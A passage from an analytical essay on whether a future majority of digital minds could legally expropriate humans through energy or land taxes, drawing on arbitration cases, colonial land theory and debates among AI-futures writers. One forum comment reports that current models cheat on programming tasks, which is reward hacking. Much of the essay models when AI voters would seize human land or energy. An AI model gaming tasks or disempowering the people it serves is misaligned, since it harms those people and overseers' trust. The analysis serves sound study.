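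IISD recounts that Burlington refused to pay the tax, Ecuador moved to seize its oil, the company suspended operations, and Ecuador occupied the fields and ended the contracts. Within about two years, enforcing the tax had left the state in control of the whole investment. The tribunal counted the occupation as expropriation, but not the tax itself.

Russia went further with Yukos, once its largest oil company. The Kremlin bankrupted it between 2003 and 2006 with multi-billion-dollar penalties for alleged tax arrears, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). The company's former shareholders sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy but exempts taxes from most of its rules. In 2014, a tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague held that the exemption covers only genuine taxes, meaning those intended to raise general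 revenue, and not measures that use the tax system to destroy a company or get rid of a political opponent. Otherwise, a state could escape the treaty by calling anything a tax. The tribunal added that even a genuine tax can expropriate if its effect is severe enough.

The shareholders had plenty of evidence of bad faith. Armed, masked men had raided the offices of Yukos's auditor, PwC, and prosecutors had brought cases against the firm. In June 2007, PwC withdrew its audits of Yukos, and the day after it announced this, prosecutors decided not to charge PwC's Russian audit firm. The arbitrators concluded that PwC had been under real pressure, but they also thought Yukos might have misled PwC about some of its trading partners, as the auditor claimed. The European Court of Human Rights, which considered the same tax bills, declined to speculate about political motives. Since motives were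 disputed even with this much evidence, they would be much harder to prove against a parliament that raised an energy tax by a cent a year.

A remedy can also arrive very late. AP (2025) reported that the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025, more than 20 years after the campaign against Yukos began. By then Russia owed over $65 billion, including interest.

### How would a flat energy tax do in court?

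If a court applied these rulings to a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the state would have little trouble showing a public purpose. The rate is about a hundred times what the harm from waste heat would justify, but raising revenue is also a public purpose, and under the Yukos ruling it is what makes a tax genuine. The state would therefore hardly need the environmental argument in court, and the argument would mainly serve to persuade voters.

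The state also would not need to single out humans explicitly. Parliament could publish studies, hold hearings and vote, and Methanex lost its case against that kind of record. A human challenging the tax would have to rely on its effect, which depends on the rate and on how much the person owns. The table compares the average person's yearly bill with a 4% return on two amounts of savings.

| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill | Share of the return on $400,000 | Share of the return on $100,000 |
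|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1,095 | 7% | 27% |
| 20 cents | $4,380 | 27% | 110% |
| 50 cents | $10,950 | 68% | 274% |
| $1 | $21,900 | 137% | 548% |

At 50 cents, the tax takes 68% of the return on $400,000, not much more than the share of each barrel that Ecuador took from Burlington. A court that followed the Burlington ruling could well say that the capital still earns a return. The test measures only what happens to the investment, not what the owner needs to live on. An oil company can carry on with lower profits, but a retired person who needs $15,000 a year has $5,050 left and has to start selling investments.

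A lasting tax on what savings can buy works much like a levy on the savings themselves. But a state could argue that its tax falls only on energy and doesn't touch anyone's savings, which still earn 4%. To reject that argument, a judge would have to be willing to consider the tax's economic effect and not only what it is charged on. The best legal protection against a slow increase may be the Santa Elena award's point about small steps, which would let a court add up thirty modest tax rises and judge them as one.

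A more basic obstacle is that investment treaties protect foreigners, so people taxed by their own government would have to rely on a constitution or a human rights treaty, which can offer more protection. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a 98% tax on the part of a civil servant's severance pay above 3.5 million forints. The tax took about 52% of the whole payment, a smaller share than Ecuador took from a barrel of oil. The court still found a violation, partly because the tax fell on someone who had just lost a job. A court that considers a tax's effect on the person as well as the asset would be far more likely to help someone spending their last savings on heat.

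### Indirect discrimination

A tax with one rate for everybody could still discriminate indirectly. Under European Union law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the best-known American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs, which kept out far more black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it could not show that the requirements had anything to do with the work.

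An energy tax that gives humans no refund would have trouble qualifying as "necessary". If the aim is to reduce harm, a state can charge everyone the same price and refund humans a sum that does not depend on their use. The tax will discourage waste just as well, so leaving out the refund is not necessary. If the aim is revenue, the refund costs only 9.1% of the proceeds in the example with a thousand digital minds per human, and a court might reasonably ask why the state needed that money.

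The state would have some good replies. In the same example, digital minds pay 91% of the tax. An inefficient brain emulation pays over a hundred times as much as a person, which suggests that the tax follows energy use rather than biology. Existing discrimination laws also protect listed traits, such as race, sex and disability, and having a body is not one of them. Humans might have to argue that needing food is similar to a disability.

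American constitutional law would help them less. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law's unequal effect on different races does not make it unconstitutional unless the law also has a discriminatory purpose. The justices worried that any other rule could endanger a whole range of taxes that weigh more heavily on poor people and on the average black American. But courts can sometimes infer that purpose from what a law targets. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1993 that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews."

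Digital minds neither eat nor breathe, so a tax on calories or breath would resemble the yarmulke tax. A tax on all energy would not, because everyone uses energy and governments have many ordinary reasons to tax it. The broader the tax, the harder it would be to infer that lawmakers were targeting people's bodies, even if the body's share of each person's bill stayed the same.

### Land that someone else could use better

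The claim that land should go to whoever can do the most with it is much older than computers. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own land by working it. His main example of land lying waste was America. He estimated that an acre of cultivated land produces ten times as much as an equally good acre lying waste, then said the true ratio was nearer a hundred to one. He concluded that someone who encloses and farms a field adds to what humanity has.

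A digital majority could claim almost the same ratio. The average person uses 6,000 square metres of farmland. If solar panels covered that land and produced an average of 5 watts per square metre, which is a cautious estimate, they would power about 107 digital minds using 280 watts each.

However, Locke required anyone who takes land to leave "enough, and as good" for others. This is easy where land is plentiful but impossible for someone taking the last good fields, so his argument would be weakest in a crowded world, where a digital majority would most want to use it.

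The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued from scarcity instead. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he wrote that peoples who lived by hunting or herding occupied more land than they would need with a reasonable amount of labor. He thought this had been acceptable when the world was emptier, but that they now had "no reason to complain" if more industrious nations, short of space, took over part of it. But he condemned the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, told settlers to stay within just bounds, and praised the Puritans and William Penn for buying their land from its inhabitants.

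Vattel argued that farmers could take some of the land hunters used because farming used land more efficiently. Digital minds could easily adapt this argument to justify replacing farms with solar farms. A later generation of digital minds might run on half the energy, and could then use the same argument against them.

One reply to Locke and Vattel is that the land was not as idle as Europeans supposed. Many peoples in eastern North America grew maize, beans and squash, and burned undergrowth to improve the hunting. Locke also valued an American acre by what its produce would sell for in England, which left out most of what it was worth to the people living on it. Valuing land by the number of digital minds per hectare has the same defect, because it counts only what the newcomers want from the land and gives no value to a wood or a farm as such.

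In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that settlers need a contract to take land that hunters or herders depend on, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejected the excuse that colonisation benefits the world, calling it a "veil of injustice" that would permit any means to a good end. On this view, a digital majority could offer to buy farmland, but being able to use the land better would not give it the right to force a sale.

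The courts mostly avoided the question. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court declined to say whether farmers have a right to expel hunters. He held that conquest gives a title that the conqueror's courts cannot deny. He was ruling on what was lawful, and he openly suggested that it might not be justified.

The removal of the Cherokee suggests that efficiency was often not the real reason for taking land. By the 1820s many Cherokee had farms, which people like Vattel said would entitle them to their land, and the nation adopted a written constitution and started a newspaper. President Andrew Jackson nevertheless defended the removal of Native peoples in 1830 by comparing forests "ranged by a few thousand savages" with a republic of farms, towns and 12 million happy people. The Supreme Court sided with the Cherokee against the state of Georgia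 in 1832, but soldiers still forced most of them out in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died.

### Evictions from the Mau Forest

Environmental reasons have served a similar purpose more recently. In a 2012 article, James Fairhead, Melissa Leach and Ian Scoones popularised the term "green grabbing" to describe the taking of land and resources for environmental ends. Their examples range from nature reserves to biofuel plantations and forests grown to offset carbon emissions. Not all of these projects are pretexts, and many protect something valuable. The dispute is over who loses their land and whether they had to lose it.

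Kenya's Mau Forest covers about 400,000 hectares, and several of the country's major rivers rise there. About 15,000 of the forest's residents were Ogiek, a people who traditionally lived by hunting and collecting honey. In October 2009, the Kenya Forest Service gave the Ogiek and other residents 30 days to leave. It said the forest was a protected water catchment and belonged to the government.

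The dispute reached the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The government told the court that it was protecting the environment in the public interest and that it had consulted and warned the Ogiek before evicting them. It also argued that the Ogiek had adopted modern ways of living and were no longer the distinct forest people they claimed to be.

In 2017, the court accepted that protecting the forest was a legitimate aim, but Kenya had produced no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the damage. Reports written wholly or partly by the government mainly blamed other settlers, badly judged logging concessions, and the government's own decisions to hand out forest land. The court found that Kenya had violated several of the Ogiek's rights, including those to property and equal treatment. In 2022, it ordered Kenya to pay them about 158 million shillings ($1.3 million) and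 give them legal title to their ancestral land.

The evictions continued in November 2023, when rangers demolished more Ogiek homes. Officials said they were removing people who had settled in the forest illegally and were destroying it.

The government was right that the forest was shrinking and that Kenya needed the water, but it was wrong about who was responsible, as it could have learned from its own reports. Taxing human breath or waste heat from human bodies would be a similar mistake, because the climate problem is real but bodies contribute almost nothing to it. Even a court victory may not protect people from expropriation, since the Ogiek won their case and still lost houses six years later.

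### What can a label do?

A charge's name affects whether people accept it, though perhaps less than politicians hope. Opponents and newspapers called Britain's Community Charge a "poll tax". Some people partly attribute the tax's quick end to that name (Olsen, Kogler and colleagues, 2019, *Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs*).

Psychologists at Columbia University tested the effect of a label in experiments published in 2010. In the first, 245 Americans chose between identical products at two prices, such as a flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345, or for $352 with a charge that would fund efforts to reduce carbon dioxide. The charge was called a "carbon tax" for some participants and a "carbon offset" for others. The two groups also read slightly different explanations of its purpose, so a second experiment, with 337 people choosing a plane ticket, changed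 only the label.

| Share who chose the dearer option | First experiment: "offset" | First experiment: "tax" | Second experiment: "offset" | Second experiment: "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

Calling the charge a "tax" made almost no difference to Democrats and a very large one to Republicans. In the second experiment, participants typed out their thoughts as they chose. When the charge was called a "tax", Republicans tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket earlier than Democrats, and people tended to choose the option whose reasons they thought of first. The word did not seem to worsen anyone's mood.

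These results only partly support the idea that a good name could hide a heavy tax. The charge was $7 on a $345 flight, about 2%, and people could refuse it. They would notice a tax that took two thirds of their income, whatever it was called. The label also had a smaller effect when the researchers asked whether the charge should be compulsory for everybody.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. *New social science research finds people are willing to put a price*, from the American environmental group EDF, describes a test EDF ran with the University of British Columbia. Travellers' willingness to pay for a flight's carbon depended on how the charge was labelled and on whether it seemed to fall on them or on the company that imports or processes the fossil fuel. An energy tax collected from power companies might therefore meet less resistance than one collected from households, even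 if households ended up paying the same amount.

Engstrom and colleagues (2026) found that describing climate policies in terms that matched voters' own politics did not raise support. A left-green description lowered support among left-leaning voters compared with a neutral one, and right-leaning voters hardly reacted. If this holds more widely, a government trying to make expropriation look legitimate might do better not to mention the environment.

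People may also misjudge a tax for reasons unrelated to its name. Vora's *Policy Blind Spots* reports experiments in which people made simple mistakes about taxes that pay their revenue back as dividends, even in abstract games with money at stake, where politics could not influence them. Vora uses this to explain why voters reject carbon taxes that would leave most of them better off. The same weakness could conceivably lead people to accept a tax that harms them. A person who hears that the state returns every cent of an energy tax in equal shares may not work out that humans still lose by it.

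### How to recognise a pretext

A genuine environmental tax should rise and fall with the harm it targets. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on clean power fails that test badly. How a government responds when the harm falls is even more revealing. If a country replaces its coal plants with solar farms and the government leaves the energy tax unchanged, the tax was probably for revenue all along. Raising revenue may be a respectable aim, but the government should then defend the tax on those grounds and explain why it wants the money from people who cannot use less energy.

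The charge should also apply to everyone who causes the same harm. In the Mau Forest, the state evicted honey collectors after licensing loggers. A legislature that taxed household energy to protect the climate, but exempted servers running on the same power, would deserve the same suspicion.

Sparing subsistence is a less reliable sign, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a cooker or a yacht, so a sincere government might tax both. But it could avoid ruining anyone by using, for example, a fixed refund or an untaxed allowance, and it would give up little by doing so. Denmark's planned livestock tax leaves 60% of a typical animal's emissions untaxed and still rewards farmers for each tonne they cut. A government that refused people similar relief would need to justify the refusal.

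An equal dividend more or less refunds a tax among people who use similar amounts of energy. To tell whether it refunds humans when digital minds also pay the tax and receive the dividend, we need to know what the average human pays and gets back. A government that published only the total returned, or only the average for all minds, could make the dividend look like a refund to humans when it wasn't. China's fee on extra children would have failed the simpler check of where the money went, since the provinces that disclosed their revenue from it did not explain how they had spent it.

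Finally, the people who pay the tax should have a say in it. In a society with a thousand digital minds per human, giving every human and digital mind one vote would leave humans with little say. Danish farmers are also a small minority, but their representatives negotiated the livestock tax before it became law. Humans would need something comparable, such as a separate vote on taxes that fall on bodily needs, or an independent body that sets the rate from published estimates of harm. Kant's demand for a contract is stricter, since it would let humans refuse the offer.

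A tax can fail one of these checks without being a pretext. Most existing carbon taxes fail at least one, and governments often need money for schools and roads. But a badly designed tax can still make people lose their homes, even if the legislators meant well. The Santa Elena and Burlington tribunals both quoted an older ruling that a government's intent matters less than the effects of its actions.

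## Would a digital majority choose such a tax?

Even if the courts allowed a ruinous tax on people, a digital majority would still have to vote for it. Under the 5-cent energy tax with an equal dividend, each digital mind gains $1.08 a year at human expense. Whether that is enough to win their votes depends on how much more the majority could take, and on whether its members worry about facing a ruinous tax themselves one day.

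### A flat with room for server racks

Two people argued about this on an internet forum in early 2026. One claimed that machines in charge of the world would keep humans in comfortable retirement, because respecting human property would make the machines' own property safer. The other asked what would happen if the machines taxed land heavily, since a flat that houses one person has room for several hundred server racks. The machines might even tax atoms, including the carbon in human bodies, which earns nothing for an AI economy.

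The optimist replied that people could hold index funds or gold, which would gain value as the economy grew, and pay the land tax out of the gains. The sceptic agreed that this would work if the rules stayed the same, but doubted they would stay the same in a world where 8 billion people did nothing useful and 8 trillion AI systems did all the work. AI systems indifferent to humans could get more of what they wanted by voting to raise taxes on land, atoms and property until humans died out.

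The sceptic compared humans to pensioners. Young voters could profit from a law that killed all retired people and shared out their savings. They don't pass one because they hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and old people have enough power to make such a law hard to organise. The sceptic thought that only the difficulty of organising would restrain AI systems, and that it wouldn't restrain them for long.

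The optimist answered that anyone who used this trick could later have it used against them. Groups do not always take what they could gain by taking, and Americans, for example, leave even the Amish alone. The optimist saw secure property as an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the one to break it. This requires that power shift unpredictably and that the parties either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The sceptic replied that this might be their real disagreement, but that the answer depended on how cautious and how specialised the AI systems were, which neither of them knew.

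Guive Assadi defends a similar view in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. It does not require the parties to like each other, trade directly or be equally strong. So even if people did no work and lived off what they owned, taking their property would make everyone's less secure, including the AI systems'. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights so that they come to depend on the same property system as people.

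The weakness of the argument is that the focal point could be "nobody takes from digital minds" instead of "nobody takes from anybody." That rule would be easy to apply because the line between a person and a program is unusually clear. For centuries English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property without making men's property less secure, and Georgia's seizure of Cherokee land did not cause white farmers to lose theirs.

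### How much is there to take?

Humans use about 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 0.01% of the nearly 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Human bodies alone need 800 gigawatts, or about 0.0005%. In the example with 8 trillion digital minds at 25 watts each, the whole society uses about a thousandth of the sunlight. If the majority confiscated every watt that humans use, each digital mind would have 27.5 watts instead of 25.

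A digital majority could gain much more from land. Farmland covers 4.8 billion hectares, around 45% of the land that is neither barren nor under ice. Solar farms on all of it, at a cautious average of 5 watts per square metre, would produce 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is 12 times what humans use, and it would raise each digital mind's supply from 25 watts to 55. A majority that wanted a substantial gain from taxing people would therefore tax their land before their energy.

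The 30 extra watts are an upper limit, because solar panels also work in deserts and at sea. Ricardo's theory of rent applies here too, so the minds would gain from taking a field only to the extent that it was better than the next best site. Barren land covers about 2.8 billion hectares, and at 5 watts per square metre it could supply 70% of what the 8 trillion minds use. While some of that land still had no panels, taking a wheat field might save them little more than some cable. Once they had covered it all, the fields would be worth much more to them.

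A digital majority could also get most of the gain without starving anyone. Two thirds of farmland is pasture, which would provide 20 of the 30 watts per mind. People would eat far less meat, but they would keep their cropland. Taking the cropland too would add the last 10 watts per mind, but people would die, so the majority would do it only if it wanted energy very badly or had no concern for people at all.

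### Would the majority fear being next?

The optimist's argument needs a majority that sees some risk in setting a precedent. A simple model gives an idea of how much risk. Suppose that taking from humans raises a digital mind's energy supply from 25 watts to some higher level, but also adds a probability *p* that a later majority will do the same to that mind and leave it with 2.5 watts. Let *u* be the value it places on each outcome. The mind is indifferent when

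*p* = (*u*(after taking) − *u*(now)) / (*u*(after taking) − *u*(after losing))

A risk-neutral mind values every extra watt equally. A risk-averse mind might instead value every doubling of its energy equally, so losing most of its energy would hurt it far more than gaining a similar amount would help.

| What the majority takes | Energy per digital mind | Added risk that deters a risk-neutral mind | Added risk that deters a risk-averse mind |
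|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 25 to 27.5 watts | above 10% | above 4% |
| All farmland | 25 to 55 watts | above 57% | above 26% |

The example is invented, but it shows that the property argument protects human energy much better than human land. A modest fear of retaliation would stop a cautious digital mind from seizing a tenth more energy. To stop the same mind from doubling its supply of land, the precedent would have to add more than a one-in-four chance of losing nearly everything.

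Nothing guarantees that AI systems would be cautious, but developers might be able to train them to be. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AI systems to value additional resources less as they gain more, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such a system might accept a modest payment rather than join a rebellion that could fail. But a tax backed by 99.9% of voters is very unlikely to fail, so a system that would never join a rebellion might willingly vote for the tax unless it feared becoming a later target.

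That fear depends on how often power changes hands, and digital minds might have more to worry about than people do. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to replace obsolete minds frequently. A mind that expects a better model to take its job next month is much like a worker close to retirement, and would want a law that protects the savings of those who no longer work. Hanson's emulations, which retire to slower speeds, would want one too.

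The fear of setting a precedent disappears if the majority consists of copies that share the same goals. A copy that wants only to see as many solar farms as possible does not care which copy owns them. It has no reason to fear a shift of power from one copy to the next, so the precedent does not threaten it. Humans would therefore be much safer if the eight trillion minds each had a different aim than if they all shared one.

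### What would humans have to trade?

Trade gives a majority another reason to leave people alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that AI systems with basic private-law rights could make many small deals with humans, and that the long-run value of these deals would make peace the best strategy for both sides. The logic is easy to write down. Suppose trade with humans earns the majority *v* a year, while seizing everything humans own earns *G* once and ends the trade. If the majority values next year's income at *δ* times this year's, peace pays when

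*v* / (1 − *δ*) > *G*

With *δ* at 0.96, the left side is 25 times *v*. If human land were worth $100 trillion to the majority, trade with humans would need to be worth more than $4 trillion a year. For a mind that ran 1,000 times faster and discounted by experienced time, the trade would need to be worth about 1,000 times as much, because each year of waiting would feel like a thousand.

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage seems to imply that people will always have something to sell that others want to buy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), explains the theory with two invented countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs fewer hours than Sylvania to make either one. When each country specialises more in what it does relatively well, Freedonia's working time falls from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's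 from 50 to 45, for the same number of hot dogs and buns.

But the theory assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that horses were still sent to the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay. The same can happen to a person whose labour is worth less than the land it takes to feed them. The average person's 6,000 square metres of farmland could power 1,200 digital minds at 25 watts each, and a person would have to be exceptionally productive to earn as much as all of those minds could. Trade probably protects people best in the early years, when digital minds still need human workers, factories and power stations, and least in the later years that the forum exchange was about.

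### Would the majority spare a small share?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

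Before anyone knows who will be in control, this deal should appeal to both sides. If losing everything has zero value, humans should take the deal unless they are at least 90% sure of getting everything. Someone who cares only about total well-being should take it unless they are 99.99% sure that super-beneficiaries will win.

It needs a very large economy, though. In the example, 0.01% of all energy would give each person less than 3 watts, when a brain alone needs 20. People would keep today's 2,500 watts only if the economy used about as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, waste heat would cause 6°C of warming at a small fraction of that, around 500 times today's energy use. At that level, 0.01% would give each person 125 watts, barely more than a body burns. The split would therefore be generous only if most of the economy were in space.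 It would also have to be a share of total wealth rather than of each resource, because 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 2 square metres per person, roughly the size of a single bed.

Shulman and Bostrom say that the harder problem is keeping the deal after the digital minds have won. They then no longer need insurance against losing, and they could take the last 0.01%, though that may seem too little for anyone to bother taking.

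Yudkowsky thinks this reply is wrong. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. But the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it, though he might spend it on something he wanted. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence's choice would likewise depend almost entirely on what it wants and very little on how much it has.

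He's right that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want, but it does mean that a weak wish is enough. To vote against the energy tax, a digital mind would only have to value human survival at more than $1.08 a year. If most of them did, the tax would fail. If only 1% did, the tax would pass, and that 1% would each have to pay $108 a year to compensate humans for their losses, more than three times what it costs to run one digital mind.

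So the outcome could depend on whether developers give digital minds a slight fondness for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to keep the deal and to pass that wish on to the minds they design. But they worry about whether it is right to engineer a mind to agree with you. Parents teach their children to respect elders and institutions, but many people would object to a parent who edited an embryo's genes for obedience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AI systems to have particular motives is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be.

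Others could use the same methods against humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a state must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In the example, a digital mind costs $33 a year to run, or about 9 cents a day. Anyone with $720 million could therefore run 8 billion loyal voters, one for every human alive, for the day of an election, not counting the cost of hardware. The digital majority might then consist of copies that all hold one rich company's opinion.

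### Retirement in a fast world

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the new world. Emulations might hesitate to rob or kill them if both groups relied on the same legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations still had human friends and relatives. If a court cancelled a human's shares, for example, every emulation with shares in the same company would worry.

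The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 reply to Hanson on Econlib, objects that emulations think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan calculates, the chance per human year would be about 40%. That figure implies about 100 generations a year:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

After two years the chance would be 63%, and after ten years humans would have less than a 1% chance of still owning anything.

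Hanson answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two that the age of emulations might last. Caplan replied that this did not show what was wrong with the arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. If the risk halved each time, because each generation inherited stronger institutions and more reason to trust them, the total risk over all future generations would be about 1%. If it doubled each time, humans would probably lose everything within eight generations, or about a month.

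Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar conclusion from history, and argue that human safety would need "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". Suppose a group loses its property in an upheaval once every 200 years on average. In a society that ran 1,000 times faster, that would happen five times a calendar year, or 400 times in an 80-year life. To give a person even a 90% chance of keeping their property for life, institutions would have to make such upheavals roughly 4,000 times rarer.

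Taxes could move just as quickly. Suppose a digital parliament holds a budget every year by its own clock, which runs 1,000 times faster than ours, and raises the energy tax by 1% each time. After 231 budgets, or about twelve weeks for humans, the tax has risen from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 50. By the end of the calendar year it is over $1,000. A court would not recognise any single increase as a taking, and a legal challenge can last much longer than a year, as in the Santa Elena case, which took more than two decades.

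Human wealth might grow quickly too. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every month or faster. Savings that doubled every month would multiply by about 4,000 in a year, but the tax in this example would multiply by about 21,000. Caplan puts the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if emulations exist. Without that growth, the savings would run out much sooner.

A constitution could slow this down by limiting how often taxes can change in calendar time, for example by allowing one increase a year with a year's notice. Digital minds would then have to live with a bad tax for what felt like centuries, but humans would see an increase coming and could perhaps do something about it.

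### Property that survives on paper

Early in 2026 several people argued online about whether human property would mean anything after superintelligence. In *on owning galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen criticised the belief that people who hold AI shares now will one day own galaxies. Lermen thinks we can't take human survival for granted, since many of the goals an AI system might have would lead it to wipe us out, and that anyone who worries about sharing out galaxies has skipped that problem.

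A commenter under Lermen's post said property might survive, as one possibility among several. AI developers already give their models written rules, such as serving users well and obeying national law. If future systems followed such rules, the commenter argued, the new order could grow out of the old one and money might keep its value. Rich politicians and executives would want that, and nobody would have time for a revolution. Others replied that today's models cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't absorbed the rules, and that a company's leaders could quietly rewrite the rules at the right moment. One pointed out that major technological changes have often let new elites push out old ones, as when industrialists displaced the landed gentry.

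All of them were discussing whether AI systems would respect the law, but a footprint tax would itself be law. A system trained never to steal would still collect a tax that parliament had passed, and might regard a person who refused to pay as the criminal. People's wealth would survive only if the legislature that writes the tax code wanted it to.

A digital majority might prefer taxing people to seizing their land, because if soldiers cleared the farms and parliament cancelled the deeds, digital landowners would have to worry about their own deeds too. A tax leaves the land registry, the banks and the contracts working as before. An owner who can't pay sells the land, the buyer gets a good title, and the register records the price as it would for any other sale. The majority gets the land and keeps the property system that it relies on for everything else. It may also find a tax easier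 to defend in public, since a tax can be described as a green or an efficient measure.

Each digital mind can tell how much it has to fear from a footprint tax. Open seizure could hit anyone, but an energy tax with an equal dividend hurts only those who use more energy than average. If a few very fast minds use much of the power, most digital minds are below the average and gain from the tax, whatever happens to humans. A land tax would be even safer for them, because at first humans would own nearly all the land. The fear of being next therefore protects humans much less from a tax on something most digital voters hardly use than it does from confiscation.

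An energy tax would still worry some digital minds. A brain emulation that needs 280 kilowatts has far more to lose from it than any person does. So does an older mind that uses twice as much power as newer models need for the same thinking. These minds could not outvote the rest, but they would have good reason to side with humans, and unlike humans, they could keep up with a budget debate that lasted only an afternoon.
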